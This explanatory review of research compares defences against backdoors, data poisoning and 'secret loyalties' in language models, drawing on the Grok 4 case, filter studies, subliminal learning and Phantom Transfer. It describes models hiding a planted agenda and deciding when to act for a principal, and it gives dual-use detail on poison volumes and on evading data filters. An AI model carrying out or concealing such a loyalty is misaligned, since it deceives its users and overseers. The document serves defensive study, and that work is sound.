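# Which defences work against both AI backdoors and secret loyalties

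## What are backdoors, data poisoning and secret loyalties, and where do they overlap?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. A trigger can be a word, a phrase, a string of random characters or, for a model that reads images, a small sticker. The payload is the behaviour the trigger sets off, such as writing insecure code, dropping safety rules or misreading a road sign. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour the attacker wants, and it is a common way of planting a backdoor.

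A model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately instilled in it an undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of one specific actor. This actor, which the literature calls the principal, may be a state, a company, a politician or an executive at the firm that built the model. Some secret loyalties stay inactive until a password appears, while others have no trigger and the model judges when to act.

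*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) distinguishes secret loyalties from overt ones, such as a directive that a developer publishes in its model spec, the document describing how its model should behave. Governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to address overt loyalties, but they can't address hidden ones, which is the reason to treat secret loyalties as a technical problem. The paper also distinguishes loyalties from emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that arises from training without anyone having directed it towards a beneficiary. A loyalty has an identifiable beneficiary that a defender can look for.

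Backdoors and secret loyalties both exploit the fact that a model learns its behaviour from enormous datasets instead of following rules its developers wrote. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on unauthorised changes to AI systems, that security tools can flag a changed line in conventional software, while the effects of poisoned data are mixed in with everything else the model has learned.

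### Routes and results

Discussions often confuse data poisoning, which is a method of attacking a model, with backdoors, which are one possible result. Poisoning can have other effects, and an attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoning anyone else's data.

Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoned data as the main route and divide it by training stage. Pre-training uses a vast body of mostly public text, so an outsider can reach it by publishing, but cannot control whether the poison survives filtering or has the intended effect. Post-training uses smaller, mostly private datasets to shape how the model responds, and poisoning those usually takes an insider. The insider may be able to study the filters first, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than public data.

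An attacker could also edit the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Banerjee and Aarne rank this route lower because tampering leaves traces, such as weights set to zero or a sudden rise in prediction error compared with saved earlier copies. But these are signs of crude damage. An edit that left general performance intact would cause no such rise, so their argument applies better to sabotage than to a carefully planted behaviour.

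The last route is to swap the whole model for another. Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), calls this probably the easiest path to a secretly loyal AI at any company that does not reliably prevent swaps. In January 2026, Davidson suspected that frontier companies did not reliably prevent them. The remedy has little to do with machine learning. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, which are short fingerprints computed from the weight file that change if anyone replaces the file.

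Banerjee and Aarne divide the results of an attack into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Under subversion they list systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties. They add in a footnote that the same technique may produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty, and that the main difference is how capable the model is. The same poisoning that gives a weak model a simple bias might give a stronger one a hidden agenda that it pursues with some skill.

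A defence that blocks a route of attack can work without any knowledge of what the attack would produce. A checksum, for example, catches a swapped model whether the replacement has a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Methods that inspect the finished model rely on assumptions about what a compromised model looks like, and assumptions that hold for backdoors may not hold for secret loyalties. Data screening falls between the two because it guards a route but usually works by recognising suspicious content.

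### How two fields came to share a problem

Research on backdoors in neural networks began some years earlier. Training was expensive, so many users outsourced it to the cloud or started from someone else's pre-trained model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how a dishonest supplier could exploit this. The researchers put backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits and then in one for American street signs, which read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a special sticker was on it. The network did well on the customer's test images, and the backdoor survived retraining for another task. The attacker controlled the training itself, so they didn't need to get anything past a data filter.

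An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so a backdoor's payload is just a wrong label. Language models produce open-ended text and increasingly take actions, so the payload can be almost any behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) traces the main steps in this research. Carlini and colleagues showed that poisoning web-scale training data is practical at modest cost. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that a backdoor can persist through safety training. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. Later work on "inductive" backdoors, described by Banerjee and Aarne, found that a model can acquire both a trigger and a payload through generalisation, even when neither appears in the training data.

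At least one case has also occurred outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and that users could then get past the model's safeguards. In March 2025, the American standards institute NIST issued a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

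The idea of secret loyalties came from a worry about political power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argued that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a state, because AI workers could replace the many people whose cooperation coups have always needed. The report lists secret loyalties as one of three risk factors, alongside AI that is openly loyal to institutional leaders and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. It compares a secretly loyal AI to a human spy who appears to serve the law while working for someone else. In its central scenario, the head of an AI company has existing systems make the next generation secretly loyal, that generation does the same to its successors, and the loyalty eventually reaches the military. The report states that all of this depends on AI well beyond what existed at the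 time. Its evidence that hidden goals are possible came from the sleeper-agent demonstrations in the backdoor literature.

The technical work followed in January 2026, when Davidson's note set out experiments in which one team plants a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it. In May, Kwon and colleagues published their definition and research agenda, and Lamerton and Roger built the first test models with narrow loyalties. Lamerton, Roger, Davidson and Banerjee all co-wrote Kwon's agenda, so agreement among these works on definitions or on the scale of the danger should not count as independent confirmation.

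### Two dimensions and four cases

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales in their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026). Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the hidden behaviour appears. At the narrow end, a token or signal defined by the attacker switches it on, and at the broad end, the model assesses every interaction for a chance to help its principal. These circumstances are called activation conditions, and a trigger is the narrowest kind. Action breadth is the range of things the model may then do, from a single pre-specified act, such as inserting a particular vulnerability, to whatever it judges would serve the principal best.

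| Case | Activation | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | Narrow: one string or pattern | Narrow: fixed in advance | A code word makes the model write insecure code |
| Narrow loyalty | Fairly narrow: a kind of situation | Fairly narrow: one kind of help to the principal | The model encourages extremists whose plans would benefit one politician |
| Password-triggered loyalty | Narrow: a password | Broad: whatever serves the principal | After the password, the model pursues a hidden goal |
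| Continuous loyalty | Broad: the model's own judgement, at all times | Broad: whatever serves the principal | The model looks for safe chances to help its principal in all its work |

Lamerton and Roger define a narrow loyalty as a shift in a model's outputs that depends on an activation condition. When the condition is present, the loyal model is measurably more likely than the original model to produce outputs that favour the principal; otherwise, the two models behave alike. The definition also requires that the shift be in place before deployment, that the model not reveal it, and that the behaviour be harmful. In their experiment, the condition was evidence that a user held extreme views that, if acted on, would help a particular politician. These conversations share no fixed string, and the wording of the replies varies, but the loyalty is confined to one kind of situation and one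 kind of response.

Lamerton and Roger use a single scale that runs from fixed-trigger backdoors through narrow loyalties to full loyalties. It works for those cases but has no place for a password-triggered loyalty, which switches on the same way a backdoor does and then acts like a continuous loyalty, so describing it takes two scales. Banerjee and Aarne's scheme has a similar gap, since they define sophisticated loyalties as needing no specific trigger.

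They also allow for broad activation with narrow action, a combination that the table omits. An example would be a model that speaks well of one government in every conversation. Banerjee and Aarne consider such bias the least worrying form of subversion, because an evaluator can expose it by asking enough political questions.

Davidson's note describes another borderline case, a password that removes a model's safeguards and makes it obey whatever instructions follow. The model could then take a very wide range of actions, but it would serve whoever knows the password rather than anyone in particular, so this is a backdoor and not a secret loyalty. Davidson finds it much less worrying than secret loyalties, but possibly much harder to defend against.

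In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon (2026) argues that the two threats differ in what the attacker specifies. A backdoor attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour, whereas an attacker who instils a secret loyalty supplies a goal and leaves the model to work out what serves it. The model must therefore represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, and judge whether acting now is worth the risk of exposure. Kwon acknowledges that backdoors no longer rely only on simple strings, since some respond to the meaning of an input and others to a trigger that varies between inputs, but the attacker still fixes the behaviour. On this account, a defender facing a password-triggered loyalty must first find the trigger, as with a backdoor, while a continuous loyalty may have no consistent link between inputs and bad outputs.

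Secret loyalties are easier to search for than triggers in one respect, because only a limited number of actors could plausibly be the principal, while almost anything can serve as a trigger. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, or 500 to 2,000 if every technical insider with access to training infrastructure is included. However, each candidate takes more work to check. Testing a suspected trigger takes one input and a look at the output, while testing for loyalty to a named person takes many scenarios and a way to tell systematic favouritism from noise.

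Evidence is also scarcest at the broad end of both scales. In May 2026, Kwon and colleagues regarded narrow loyalties as demonstrated but were unsure whether existing methods could produce broader ones. A month later, Banerjee and Aarne thought that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker, though they might soon acquire them. However, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* says that models can probably already understand a principal's goals well enough for this, or soon will.

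### The Grok 4 case

The literature cites one deployed model as an example of something close to a loyalty. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. *Grok* (Willison, 2025) describes how the programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched the web and then Musk's posts on X for his stance, and answered "Israel".

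The behaviour was inconsistent. Another user's Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, the model ran general searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. The system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, did not mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model looked for Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

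On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. According to Willison's note of the same day, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. On 13 July, The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) had reported prompt text in which xAI said this behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model.

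None of this shows intent, so it doesn't establish a deliberate secret loyalty. The accidental explanation fits the details well, especially the change in behaviour when the question no longer asked for Grok's own view. The behaviour wasn't concealed either, since users could see the searches in the model's reasoning and the model repeated its system prompt on request. Looking up someone's opinion is also not the same as advancing that person's interests.

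The accidental explanation is not proven either. A clean system prompt is no evidence about how the model was trained, and xAI's promise to fix the underlying model suggests that the tendency did not come from the prompt alone. xAI also released Grok 4 without a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, as MarketBeat's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* noted. Outsiders therefore had little to check the company's account against.

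In their summary, Kwon and colleagues say that someone must have caused a loyalty intentionally, and they cite Grok as an illustration "whether deliberate or not". They are less careful in the paper's abstract, where they define a secretly loyal model without mentioning intent and say that a deployed model "systematically" consulted one person's views. Willison's mixed results don't support a claim that strong. If the definition includes intent, Grok 4 is an example of what a loyalty might look like from outside. It also shows a limit of behavioural tests, which can reveal that a model gives one person special weight but not how it came to do so.

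### What counts as transfer

Tests of a defence differ in what the defender can see. A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, which a customer could also see. A white-box method also uses the model's weights and internal activity. With either method, the defender may start with no hints or may already know the principal and the activation condition. Researchers call this starting knowledge the affordance level. To check whether a method is right, they usually test it on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known hidden flaw.

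A false positive is an alarm over something harmless. When bad cases are rare, false positives can far outnumber correct detections. Suppose 100 documents in a set of 100,000 are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It will flag 90 poisoned documents and 999 clean ones. A common summary score for detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC doesn't account for how rare the bad cases are, so a detector with an excellent score can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Tests for secret loyalties can also produce false positives because an innocent model may say loyal-sounding things when an auditor presses it. Auditors can guard against this with a matched control, which is a test or model identical to the one under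 study except for the feature of interest, such as the name of the principal.

A defence transfers between backdoors and secret loyalties when its assumptions hold for the other threat and a test on that threat confirms that it works. Both conditions are necessary, since a method can pass a test because of a quirk in one model organism and fail on the next, and a plausible argument that a defence will transfer can be wrong.

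Testing whether a method carries over to secret loyalties gives much stronger evidence than arguing about it, and a test can also show that the method does not carry over. Lamerton and Roger, for example, ran auditing techniques that others had developed for hidden objectives in general on loyal models. Kwon argues, without reporting an experiment, that trigger reconstruction may not apply to a continuous loyalty, because it looks for the shortcut that a fixed trigger creates inside a model and a continuous loyalty has no fixed trigger. This argument is plausible. Kwon is more hopeful about data filters, suggesting that they should do better against loyalties because a general goal probably takes more poisoned examples to instil than a fixed response to a trigger, but reports no experiment for this either.

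In January 2026, Davidson's note supposed that black-box audits of the day could probably catch a secret loyalty. But by May, Lamerton and Roger had loyal models that such audits could not reliably tell from ordinary ones unless the auditor knew the principal. They tested only a narrow loyalty in fairly small models, not the continuous kind. A result for one row of the table does not carry over to the others without a further argument or, better, a further test. Kwon and colleagues list benchmarking existing backdoor and auditing defences against loyalties among their five research directions.

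## Can screening the training data catch both?

Screening means examining training data before a model learns from it, and removing or investigating whatever looks suspicious. It can stop an attack before the developer has paid for a training run, but it helps only if the model trains on the same data the developer screened. Tamper-evident records can help establish this.

There are two main approaches. Statistical methods from the early backdoor literature look for examples that differ markedly from the rest once a neural network has processed them. More recently, researchers have had a language model read and judge each example.

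### Looking for outliers

The statistical methods exploit a mismatch between the poisoned examples and their labels. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of planes to an image set, puts a small mark on each and labels them "bird". A network trained on this set learns to treat the mark as strong evidence for "bird". It then gives the marked planes and the real birds the same label for different reasons, and the difference shows up in its internal activity.

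Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a test. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records, for every image, the list of numbers that one of the later layers produces. This list is the image's representation, and it can be treated as a point in space. For each label, the defender subtracts the average representation and finds the direction in which the points spread out most. Each image then gets an outlier score:

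τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(xᵢ) is the representation of image i, R̄ is the average representation for its label, and v is the direction of greatest spread (the top singular vector). The score is the squared distance between R(xᵢ) and R̄ along v. The defender assumes an upper limit on how many images could be poisoned, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring images, and retrains the model from scratch.

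On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, this method removed most or all of the poison. In one case, 7 of 500 poisoned images remained, and the share of marked images that the network misclassified fell from 89.8% to 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation failed on raw pixels because poisoned and clean images separate only in the features the network has learned.

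Tran and colleagues also proved that the method is guaranteed to work if the squared distance between the averages of the clean and poisoned groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is a ceiling on the variance within each group and ε is the poisoned share. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the guarantee requires the averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart. For 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, the figure is about 1,550. The method can succeed with less separation, but rare poison is still a problem because a tiny group hardly affects the direction of greatest spread.

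Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for two groups instead of one direction. Their defender records the activity of the network's last hidden layer and compresses it to about ten dimensions, then an algorithm splits the examples under each label into two clusters. The algorithm returns two clusters even for clean data, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable check was to retrain without the suspect cluster and have the new network classify it. The new network would still classify real birds as birds, but it would recognise marked planes that had been labelled as birds as planes. The method found poisoned handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy and made no errors on traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was an invented signature at the end of the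 text.

These results depended on fairly conspicuous attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test of spectral signatures in which the defender knew which class was poisoned and could discard 135 of 800 images to find 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, the method found none, because the poisoned images lay among the clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering is similarly weak when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel.

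Both methods are also hard to use against a loyalty because they sort examples by label, and the text that trains a language model has no such labels. They also rely on a marked example contradicting its label, and a conversation that teaches a model to favour someone may contain no such contradiction. The nearest test comes from *Phantom Transfer*, in which Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned data that gives a model a hidden fondness for a chosen country, religion or politician. They trained GPT-4.1 Mini on data meant to make it admire Ronald Reagan. When they filtered the data with spectral signatures, the model named Reagan as its favourite in 78% of answers, the same share as when they removed a random tenth of the data. Activation clustering reduced this only to 64%.

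That is weaker evidence against the two methods than it looks. Draganov and colleagues took their representations from a separate, general-purpose text model, so they skipped the step in which training amplifies the poison. Their datasets were also entirely poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poisoned examples to stand out from. The result shows that the methods fail against this form of the attack, but it is still unknown how they would do against a few hundred loyalty examples in an otherwise clean dataset.

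### Having a language model read the data

A language model can judge an example by its meaning, so it needs neither labels nor a contradiction. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the data used to train their narrowly loyal model, which encourages extremists whose plans would help one politician. They mixed the poisoned conversations into WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, at three concentrations. They then drew 100 random transcripts from each mix and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each was as training data, from 1 to 5.

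| Poisoned share of the mix | Poisoned transcripts expected in 100 | Transcripts rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 36–92% |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 23–88% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) | 6–79% |

These counts are too small to establish a decline on their own. The intervals overlap heavily, and one more or one fewer hit in the bottom row would change 33% to 67% or 0%.

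Even so, a decline would be expected, because exactly two harmless transcripts got the top rating in every mix. Samples with less poison had fewer true hits but the same number of false alarms, so a smaller share of the flags were correct.

Lamerton and Roger report what share of the flagged transcripts were poisoned, but not what share of the poisoned ones the monitor flagged. A rough estimate from the sample sizes is that, at the lowest concentration, the monitor flagged about one in three poisoned transcripts and about 2% of the harmless ones. An appendix to their earlier write-up gives the sample as 200 transcripts, which would halve both estimates.

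They argue that a developer can accept this precision because the monitor only has to raise an alarm. At the lowest concentration, the two false alarms were sexually explicit or otherwise graphic chats, while the correct alarm was a conversation in which the assistant gave practical guidance for political violence. A person reading the three transcripts would notice the difference. Such a conversation has no innocent explanation in post-training data, so a single one should be enough to start a full investigation.

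This is a good argument that screening catches blatant data, but it has little to do with loyalty. The monitor's instructions did not mention loyalties, principals or politicians, and the monitor probably reacted to the violence. It should catch a backdoor with an equally violent payload, but it would probably miss a loyalty taught through polite examples, such as investment advice that always favours one company. Draganov and colleagues found that a judge with no details of the attack caught every example of a standard backdoor that uses the conspicuous trigger word "BadMagick", while wrongly flagging 6% of the rest. The judge succeeded in both tests because the poisoned data was easy to recognise, whether it taught a backdoor or a loyalty.

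### When the poison is rare

A flag is quite informative at the concentrations in the table, but an attacker who publishes poisoned pages and hopes that a developer collects them works at far lower concentrations. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

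Suppose a monitor performs as well on web pages as Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have done on the most diluted mix, catching a third of the poison and wrongly flagging 2% of everything else. In a corpus of 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 83 poisoned documents and 2 million harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read about 24,000 documents for each poisoned one they found. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to below one in a million.

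The developer could instead delete everything the monitor flags. That would remove 2% of the corpus, which may be acceptable unless the deletions fall heavily on one subject, such as politics. About 167 poisoned documents would remain. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a smaller number failed to implant a backdoor and a larger number succeeded, so 167 might or might not be enough. But an attacker who expected the filter could publish 375 documents, of which about 250 would survive.

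Larger corpora make this worse, because the number of documents the attacker needs stays roughly constant while the harmless material grows. Post-training datasets are easier to screen because they are smaller, so a developer can read a larger share of them. Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned examples also matters most in post-training, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

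### Does a loyalty need more data than a backdoor?

The calculation would favour screening more if a secret loyalty took far more than 250 documents, as Kwon expects. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* adds that each loyalty example might also look more suspicious, because the data has to identify the principal and may have to show the model reasoning about when to act and when to stay hidden. Kwon considers this argument weaker than the one about the number of documents.

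Lamerton and Roger provide the only direct comparison between a backdoor and a secret loyalty. They trained a backdoor with the same 7-billion-parameter model and training method as their loyalty, so that a fixed sentence triggered a short declaration of love for the politician. The backdoor appeared abruptly between 640 and 832 training samples and worked every time by 896. For a while it also fired on up to 21% of inputs without the trigger, but this fell to 1% by 16,000 samples. The narrow loyalty came from a dataset of about 60,000 conversations and appeared in about 70% of the situations where it should have. They attribute the gap to the loyalty being a more complex behaviour.

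The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 60,000 figure is the size of the file the researchers used. A smaller file might have worked, but they did not track the loyalty as it developed, so the minimum is unknown. About 35% of the file consisted of conversations that taught the model when not to act. A version trained without them showed the loyalty slightly more often, in 77% of the right situations, but also acted in 19% of the conversations about other politicians. Those examples made the loyalty more precise, and an attacker in a hurry might not need that precision.

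The two behaviours differ in more than complexity. The backdoor's payload was a harmless sentence, while the loyalty required the model to give violent advice that it had learned to refuse. Some of the extra data may have been needed to overcome that training. A fairer control would be a fixed-trigger backdoor that makes the model give the same violent advice.

A commenter on Kwon's post objected that loyalty should be easy to teach. A model trained on the internet has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants, and how a person who secretly served it would behave. Its training data includes many advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees who hide an agenda. On this view, the attacker only has to connect a cue to a character the model can already imitate, which should take little data. The commenter pointed to an experiment in which researchers trained a model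 on harmless-looking biographical details and got it to answer as Adolf Hitler, but only when the request came in a particular format.

Kwon conceded the point about knowledge but replied, in the same discussion, that it takes data to instil a disposition to pursue the principal's interests in settings unlike the training examples. A model that has learned to give forbidden advice to a government's supporters may not go on to sabotage a rival government's software. Neither side had measured this, and the commenter agreed that the way to find out was to do the training. The published evidence does not settle the question either. The loyalty that took 60,000 conversations was narrow, so a broad one could take more, or it could take less if it draws on a character the model already knows. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

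An attacker may also be able to get around data screening. Kwon notes that some developers train models using a written set of principles, and that someone who altered this document might instil a general goal without much poisoned data. The document is short enough for people to read in full, so protecting it mostly means controlling who can change it.

### Data that looks innocent

The poisoned data discussed so far contained something a reader could find. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and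 separators. A "student" model trains on the remaining answers and, when asked for its favourite animal, often says "cat".

The trait survives even the strictest content filter, one that lets through only numbers, because the teacher's choice of numbers carries it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this as the student learning a direction in its internal activity that has about the same effect as the teacher's instruction. This also helps explain the attack's main limit, that it works best when teacher and student start from the same base model.

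Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues considered it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's weights. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it also depended on the system prompt. One student model trained with its usual prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt but only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. This fragility is only partly reassuring for defenders, because a trait that appears only under one prompt is itself a kind of backdoor, and a test under a different prompt would miss it.

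Feng, Springer and colleagues disputed this account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026). They adjusted the learning rate separately for each size of add-on and found that the smaller the add-on, the stronger the transfer. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights had all been trained. Full training also transmitted the trait, but it needed orders of magnitude more data. Penalties that hold a model close to its original weights strengthened the transfer as well. These results suggest that restraining training in these ways makes hidden traits more likely to transfer, contrary to what a developer might have hoped.

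One defence did work in the laboratory. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait is passed on through the few positions in the text where teacher and student would have chosen different numbers, and that hiding those positions during training eliminates it. This helps a developer who has the teacher or can guess its bias, but one who has only the finished data has no obvious way to find these positions.

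Inductive backdoors use readable text, but each piece of it is harmless on its own. The best-known case, the Hitler experiment, transmitted a whole persona. Filters have done fairly well against this kind of data when the defender knew what to look for. Draganov and colleagues tested two filters on the original researchers' datasets, with full knowledge of the attack. A check for unusual word frequencies caught all the Hitler examples but none in a second dataset about Israeli dishes. A language-model judge caught all the examples in both, with almost no false alarms. Draganov and colleagues do not report how well a judge would do without knowledge of the attack, which a real defender would lack.

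Phantom Transfer was designed to get past even an informed judge. A teacher model, instructed to admire a target such as the United Kingdom, gave brief answers to ordinary requests. Draganov and colleagues removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the target, then every answer in which a judge detected any trace of admiration. The remaining data looked like examples of concise writing. Student models trained on it still came to favour the target, including students from a different company's model family. Subliminal learning had mostly failed to transfer preferences between model families.

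None of the eleven defences tested stopped the attack consistently. None of the four main filters flagged more than 5.8% of the poison, even when the judge knew the target and the method. Training a classifier on real examples of the poison stopped the attack for only one of the four targets. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped more than the study's summary suggests. With GPT-4.1 as the student, mentions of Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%, but with GPT-4.1 Mini they fell from 78% to 24%.

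The low detection rates partly follow from how the researchers built the data. They had already used GPT-5.1-mini, with an explanation of the attack, to discard everything it found suspicious. The informed judge in the test was the same model, so it is not surprising that it found little the second time. The test is realistic, since an attacker can run a defender's likely filters in advance, but it does not show that the data contains nothing to find. Some of the few examples the judge did remove are recognisably British, such as a party checklist that includes "bin liners".

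Later work supports this reading. Feng and colleagues report that language-model judges and human readers can often identify the hidden preference from Phantom Transfer data. Draganov and colleagues had not formally tested human readers. Feng and colleagues also report that separate work by Conmy, Casademunt and colleagues traces the transfer between model families to such leftover meaning. Recognising that a dataset favours Britain is a different task from picking out the poisoned examples, and it may be more useful, because a developer who detects the bias can reject the entire dataset.

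Phantom Transfer also needs a high proportion of poisoned data. Most of the datasets were 100% poisoned, and when Draganov and colleagues diluted them, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for simple backdoors. An outsider with a few hundred web pages could not carry out this attack. A realistic attacker would supply or generate much of a fine-tuning dataset, so knowing where the data came from would help even when reading it does not.

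### From a preference to a loyalty

These attacks mostly transmitted preferences. Draganov and colleagues measured success by asking the model 50 versions of "Name your favourite" and counting how often it named the target. A model that answers "the United Kingdom" has not concealed anything, weighed the risk of exposure or done anything for the British government. Direct questions like these also exposed the preference fairly easily, but they worked much less well when the preference appeared only if the user mentioned Reagan.

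That version comes closest to a password-triggered loyalty. Half of its data was poisoned, and the resulting models named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question referred to Reagan. Data that passes these filters can therefore teach a model when to express a preference, as well as the preference itself. But the payload was only a one-word answer, and the reverse pairing, in which mentions of Catholicism were supposed to make the model express admiration for Reagan, worked much worse.

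*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* says that a preference like this is far from a strategic loyalty, and that whether innocent-looking data can instil such a loyalty is one of the most important open questions in the field. There are reasons to doubt that it can. The strength of Phantom Transfer varied unpredictably across 30 public figures, and nobody has identified exactly what carries the preference. To instil a loyalty, an attacker would have to give the model several dispositions together, including discretion, through a channel that the attacker cannot control precisely.

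However, traits other than tastes have also passed through filtered data. In the original subliminal learning work, as Kwon describes it, a misaligned teacher made its student misaligned through written reasoning, even though the researchers had removed the obvious signs. Phantom Transfer also affected a larger share of its targets in bigger models. None of these studies gave the teacher a secret agenda to pursue on someone's behalf and then checked whether the student pursued it too, so they don't show whether a loyalty can get past a filter in the same way as a preference.

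## Can methods that reconstruct a hidden trigger find a loyalty?

A defender who doesn't have the training data, or can't rely on it, has to examine the finished model. One way to do this is trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion. The defender searches for an input that switches the model into some other behaviour, and treats an input that does so unusually easily as a sign of a backdoor.

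### The smallest change that forces a label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to image classifiers. Making a classifier label an arbitrary picture as a ship normally requires changing much of the picture. If an attacker has planted a backdoor that produces the label "ship", adding a small sticker to any picture is enough. The defender doesn't know the sticker or the label it produces, but can measure how much of a picture must be changed to produce each label.

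The search for one label, t, adjusts a mask m, which sets how opaque the paint is at each pixel, and a pattern p, which sets its colour. The painted version of an image x is:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

An optimiser then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise this sum over a set of ordinary images:

CE(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁

Here f is the classifier and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives label t a low probability, so minimising the first term pushes every image towards t. The second term is the total amount of paint, weighted by λ, and it keeps the mask small. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on a newer attack, describes a version that makes up to 300 adjustments per label and stops early once the classifier's average confidence in t reaches 99%.

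After repeating the search for every label, the defender has one mask size per label and checks whether the smallest is abnormally small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the anomaly index:

index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor, and the label with the smallest mask is the suspected target.

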